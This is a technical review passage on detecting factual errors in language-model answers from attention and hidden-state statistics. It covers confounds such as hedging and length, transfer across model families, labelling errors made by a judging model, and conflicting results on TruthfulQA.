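Even among answers of equal length, a statistic may change for reasons other than a factual error. Yeats and colleagues tested this by giving Llama-3.1-8B their template answers as input instead of having it generate its own. They measured the attention score and two statistics of the hidden states.

Let *H* hold the hidden states of a text's *m* tokens at one layer, one row per token. The matrix *HH*ᵀ then contains the dot products between the tokens' vectors. If its eigenvalues are *λ_i*, the two statistics are

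$$\text{hidden score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \ln\lambda_i, \qquad \text{matrix entropy} = -\sum_i q_i\ln q_i, \quad q_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}.$$

The hidden score and matrix entropy are both higher when the vectors point in more varied directions. Two perpendicular vectors of length 1 have eigenvalues 1 and 1, which give a hidden score of 0 and a matrix entropy of 0.69. If the vectors are nearly parallel, with a dot product of 0.9, the eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, the hidden score falls to −0.83, and the matrix entropy falls to 0.20.

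The table gives AUROCs for the most severe version of each change, at whichever layer worked best:

| Change to the answer | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number, multiplication | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Wrong number, historical dates | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Wrong number, word counting | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Wrong number, all subjects | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
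| Hedged with a word such as "maybe", all subjects | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Answers a different question, all subjects | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Cut off early, all subjects | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| Repeated with conflicting numbers, all subjects | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

Several of these changes don't make the answer false. "Maybe 2438" still gives the right product, and a correct answer to a different question is still a true statement. Yet all three statistics detected both changes better than they detected wrong numbers. On multiplication, a hedging word alone gave an AUROC of 0.99 for every statistic, higher than the largest numerical errors did. A detector built on these statistics to catch factual errors would raise many false alarms on hedged answers.

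Matrix entropy adds to the evidence that the last two rows reflect length. Its maximum, ln *m*, rises with text length, while the other two statistics tend to fall. If length drove the results, matrix entropy should have the opposite polarity to the other two on both truncated and repeated answers, and it does.

Small errors were also harder to detect than large ones. On multiplication, the attention score's AUROC was 0.71 for the smallest errors and 0.86 for the largest. Yeats and colleagues chose the best of 32 layers for each result, so a value such as 0.53 is not evidence of a signal.

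### Mixing subjects

The attention score detected wrong numbers less well when subjects were mixed than in any single subject, partly because its typical value differs more between subjects than between right and wrong answers.

Suppose correct answers score −1.0 in one subject and −2.0 in another, and wrong answers always score 0.2 higher. Within each subject the AUROC is 1. In an equal mixture of the two, wrong answers from the second subject (−1.8) score below correct answers from the first (−1.0), so a quarter of the pairs of wrong and correct answers are ranked incorrectly and the AUROC is 0.75. With *k* subjects spaced 1.0 apart, the AUROC is (*k* + 1)/(2*k*), which is 0.67 for three subjects and approaches 0.5 as *k* grows.

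The best layer also differed. Wrong products showed up most clearly in the last two layers, and wrong dates and counts mostly in the middle ones.

Yeats and colleagues propose a correction that compares each answer with altered versions of itself. They add −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the number in the answer, compute the statistic *f* for all six versions, and measure how far the original lies from their average:

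$$f^{*} = \frac{f(\text{original}) - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation over the altered versions. A correct answer should score lower than its altered versions, while a wrong one should not stand out.

For the smallest errors, with all subjects mixed, this raised the attention score's AUROC by 34 points, from 0.55 to 0.89. The two hidden-state statistics each rose about 40 points, to 0.96.

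All the versions share the same question and have almost the same length, so neither difficulty nor length can explain the improvement. This result is some of the best evidence that attention weights carry information about whether an answer is right, though that information may be simpler than it seems. If an answer is off by one, the correct number is among the altered versions, so the test resembles a multiple-choice question. The model's own probability for each of the seven numbers might work just as well, but Yeats and colleagues don't report that comparison.

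The method is also hard to apply outside arithmetic and dates. Someone has to find the words that state the answer and supply plausible alternatives, and the model has to process the text seven times. The tests covered one model, and all the answers followed one template.

### Transfer to other models

If errors changed attention in the same way in every model, a detector trained on some models should work on others. *CHORD* tests this on seven benchmarks with eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families. It trains each detector on two families and tests it on the third.

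LapEigvals was the only attention-based detector in the comparison, and its AUROC averaged 0.498, no better than guessing. Three older detectors trained on hidden states did little better, at 0.51 to 0.52. Perplexity, which needs no training, averaged about 0.65.

The version of LapEigvals in this test differs greatly from the original. To make models with different numbers of heads comparable, the researchers took the mean and standard deviation of the eigenvalues across each layer's heads. Opposite signals from different heads can cancel in the mean. They also used a fixed number of answer tokens, so the features could hardly reflect length. The result shows that this adaptation doesn't transfer, but other attention features might.

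A second experiment suggests that the features do contain some signal. The researchers kept the model the same, trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh. The adapted LapEigvals averaged 0.636 across benchmarks on Qwen3-14B and 0.647 on Qwen3.5-35B. Its error detection carried over to new questions to some extent, but not to new model families.

The paper's detector, also called CHORD, describes each answer by the relations, including distances, between hidden-state vectors from different tokens and layers. It averaged 0.804 on unseen families. Geometric relations can transfer between models when the raw vectors don't. In an early test, raw hidden states transferred at 0.47 to 0.52, while relations computed with a fixed formula reached 0.69 to 0.73.

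CHORD's average also depended on its training procedure, which holds out one of the source models at each step and favours updates that also help on that model. Without this procedure, the average fell to 0.727. The researchers didn't train attention features this way, so it is unclear whether similar training would help them transfer better. No experiment combined a new model family with a new benchmark.

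### Labels from a judging model

Many of the studies use a language model to label answers, and its mistakes affect the scores. How often it makes mistakes is uncertain. In *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, GPT-4 agreed with manual checks 87% to 92% of the time, but the figure for each model has a margin of error of roughly 5 to 7 points.

Suppose a share *α* of the answers labelled as hallucinations are in fact correct, and a share *β* of those labelled correct are hallucinations. If these mistakes are unrelated to the detector's score, a true AUROC of *A* appears as

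$$A_{\text{observed}} = 0.5 + (A - 0.5)(1 - \alpha - \beta).$$

Random labelling mistakes make a detector look worse than it is. With 10% of each group mislabelled, a true AUROC of 0.85 appears as 0.78. The effect is larger when hallucinations are rare. If 15% of answers are hallucinated and the judge mislabels 10% of each kind, 39% of the answers labelled as hallucinations are actually correct, and a true AUROC of 0.85 appears as 0.71.

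Systematic labelling mistakes can make a detector look better than it is. Jalilifard and colleagues counted an entire answer as hallucinated if it contained one invented detail, and they note that a judging model may fail to flag such an answer. Long answers have more room for invented details, so the judge may miss more hallucinations among them. A detector that treated short answers as suspicious would then score better because of the judge's mistakes.

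Studies also differ in how they label uncertainty. *CHORD* counts "I don't know" as truthful, and Binkowski and colleagues put refusals in a separate category. Yeats and colleagues, who didn't need a judge, treat a hedged but correct answer as a form of hallucination. The choice of definition alone could raise or lower the measured performance of a statistic that responds to hedging.

### Conflicting results on TruthfulQA

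TruthfulQA contains questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, and studies of attention disagree sharply about it. In the tests by Dahlem and colleagues, attention measures scored between 0.52 and 0.61, while the trained probes in *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, including LapEigvals, scored between 0.73 and 0.85. Both studies used Llama-3.1-8B, so the choice of model can't explain the whole gap. Their designs differ in many other ways:

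| | Dahlem and colleagues | Jalilifard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.81 and 0.85 |
| Source of the answers | Benchmark | The model itself |
| Answers to the same question | Several | One per sampling temperature |
| Labels | Benchmark | GPT-4 |
| Features | Three summaries of the whole model | Four numbers per head |
| Length control | Yes | No |

Training doesn't explain the gap, because the 0.61 also comes from a trained logistic probe. Controlling for length probably explains little of it either, because length alone scored only 0.56 on the benchmark's answers, which left little effect to remove. Length might predict errors better in answers that models wrote themselves, but Jalilifard and colleagues don't report a length-only baseline for those answers.

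The number of features could matter more. With four features for each of Llama's 1,024 heads, a probe can learn a separate sign for each head, which it can't do from a summary over all heads.

The choice of answers is another likely cause. Llama would never have generated many of the benchmark's false statements, and its own mistakes may produce different attention patterns. Forced scoring doesn't itself distort the measurement, because a causal model produces the same attention weights whether it reads a text or writes it.

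The reuse of questions may matter even more. Dahlem and colleagues scored 1,963 answers from a benchmark with 817 questions, so the same question appears with several answers, right and wrong. Recognising a difficult question does little to help a probe tell the right answers from the wrong ones. When each question has only one answer, a probe can do well by learning which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. Van Dijk's probe, for example, reached 0.767 from the prompt alone.

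Results from probes that were not trained on TruthfulQA fit this explanation. In *CHORD*, the adapted LapEigvals was trained on six other benchmarks and scored about 0.63 on the two Qwen models' own answers to TruthfulQA. The original LapEigvals, trained on TriviaQA, scored 0.522 on TruthfulQA. Both scores are close to the range Dahlem and colleagues report, although neither test controlled for length or used supplied answers. Much of a score such as 0.85 may therefore come from patterns specific to TruthfulQA's questions.

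Dahlem and colleagues instead suggest that a model can repeat a misconception because it lacks the right knowledge, with nothing unusual in its attention, so there is nothing for the measures to detect. They acknowledge that the answers, with a median length of 10 tokens, may also be too short for the measures to work.

A better test would sample several answers to each question from one model and compare right and wrong answers to the same question at similar lengths. It would also use different questions for training and testing. If a probe with features from every head still scored around 0.8, the signal would have to come from the answers themselves.

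### Comparison with hidden states

Attention measures also need to be worth using when other internal signals are available. Dahlem and colleagues compared theirs with the hidden-state score from *LLM-Check*, which they call a probe, although it is a fixed formula closely related to the hidden score above. They report that the hidden-state score had the best or joint-best length-controlled AUROC in 7 of 11 settings, but their table lists 12 settings with such a score, and it is best or tied for best in 8.

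The hidden-state score ranged from 0.59 to 0.72, so it was not a strong detector either, and many of the confidence intervals overlap. Attention measures scored higher in the other four settings, three of which were on HaluEval, where length control is least reliable. On MedHallu and TruthfulQA, the hidden-state score matched or beat the attention measures in every model except Flan-T5's decoder on TruthfulQA, where it was 0.01 lower. The comparison covers only small, older models, because Dahlem and colleagues didn't compute it for Llama or Qwen.

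Results are similar for larger models. *CHORD* tested detectors on an unseen benchmark, where a classifier on a single hidden-state vector averaged 0.681 on Qwen3-14B and 0.684 on Qwen3.5-35B, about 0.04 higher than the adapted LapEigvals on both.

Hidden states are also easier to obtain, since fast attention programs that discard the attention weights still produce them. But a hidden-state score shows only that an answer looks unusual. Dahlem and colleagues argue that attention measures can also show how information failed to reach the right tokens, for example through a bottleneck. That would justify using attention measures even at a slightly lower AUROC, but only if the bottlenecks they indicate actually cause errors.
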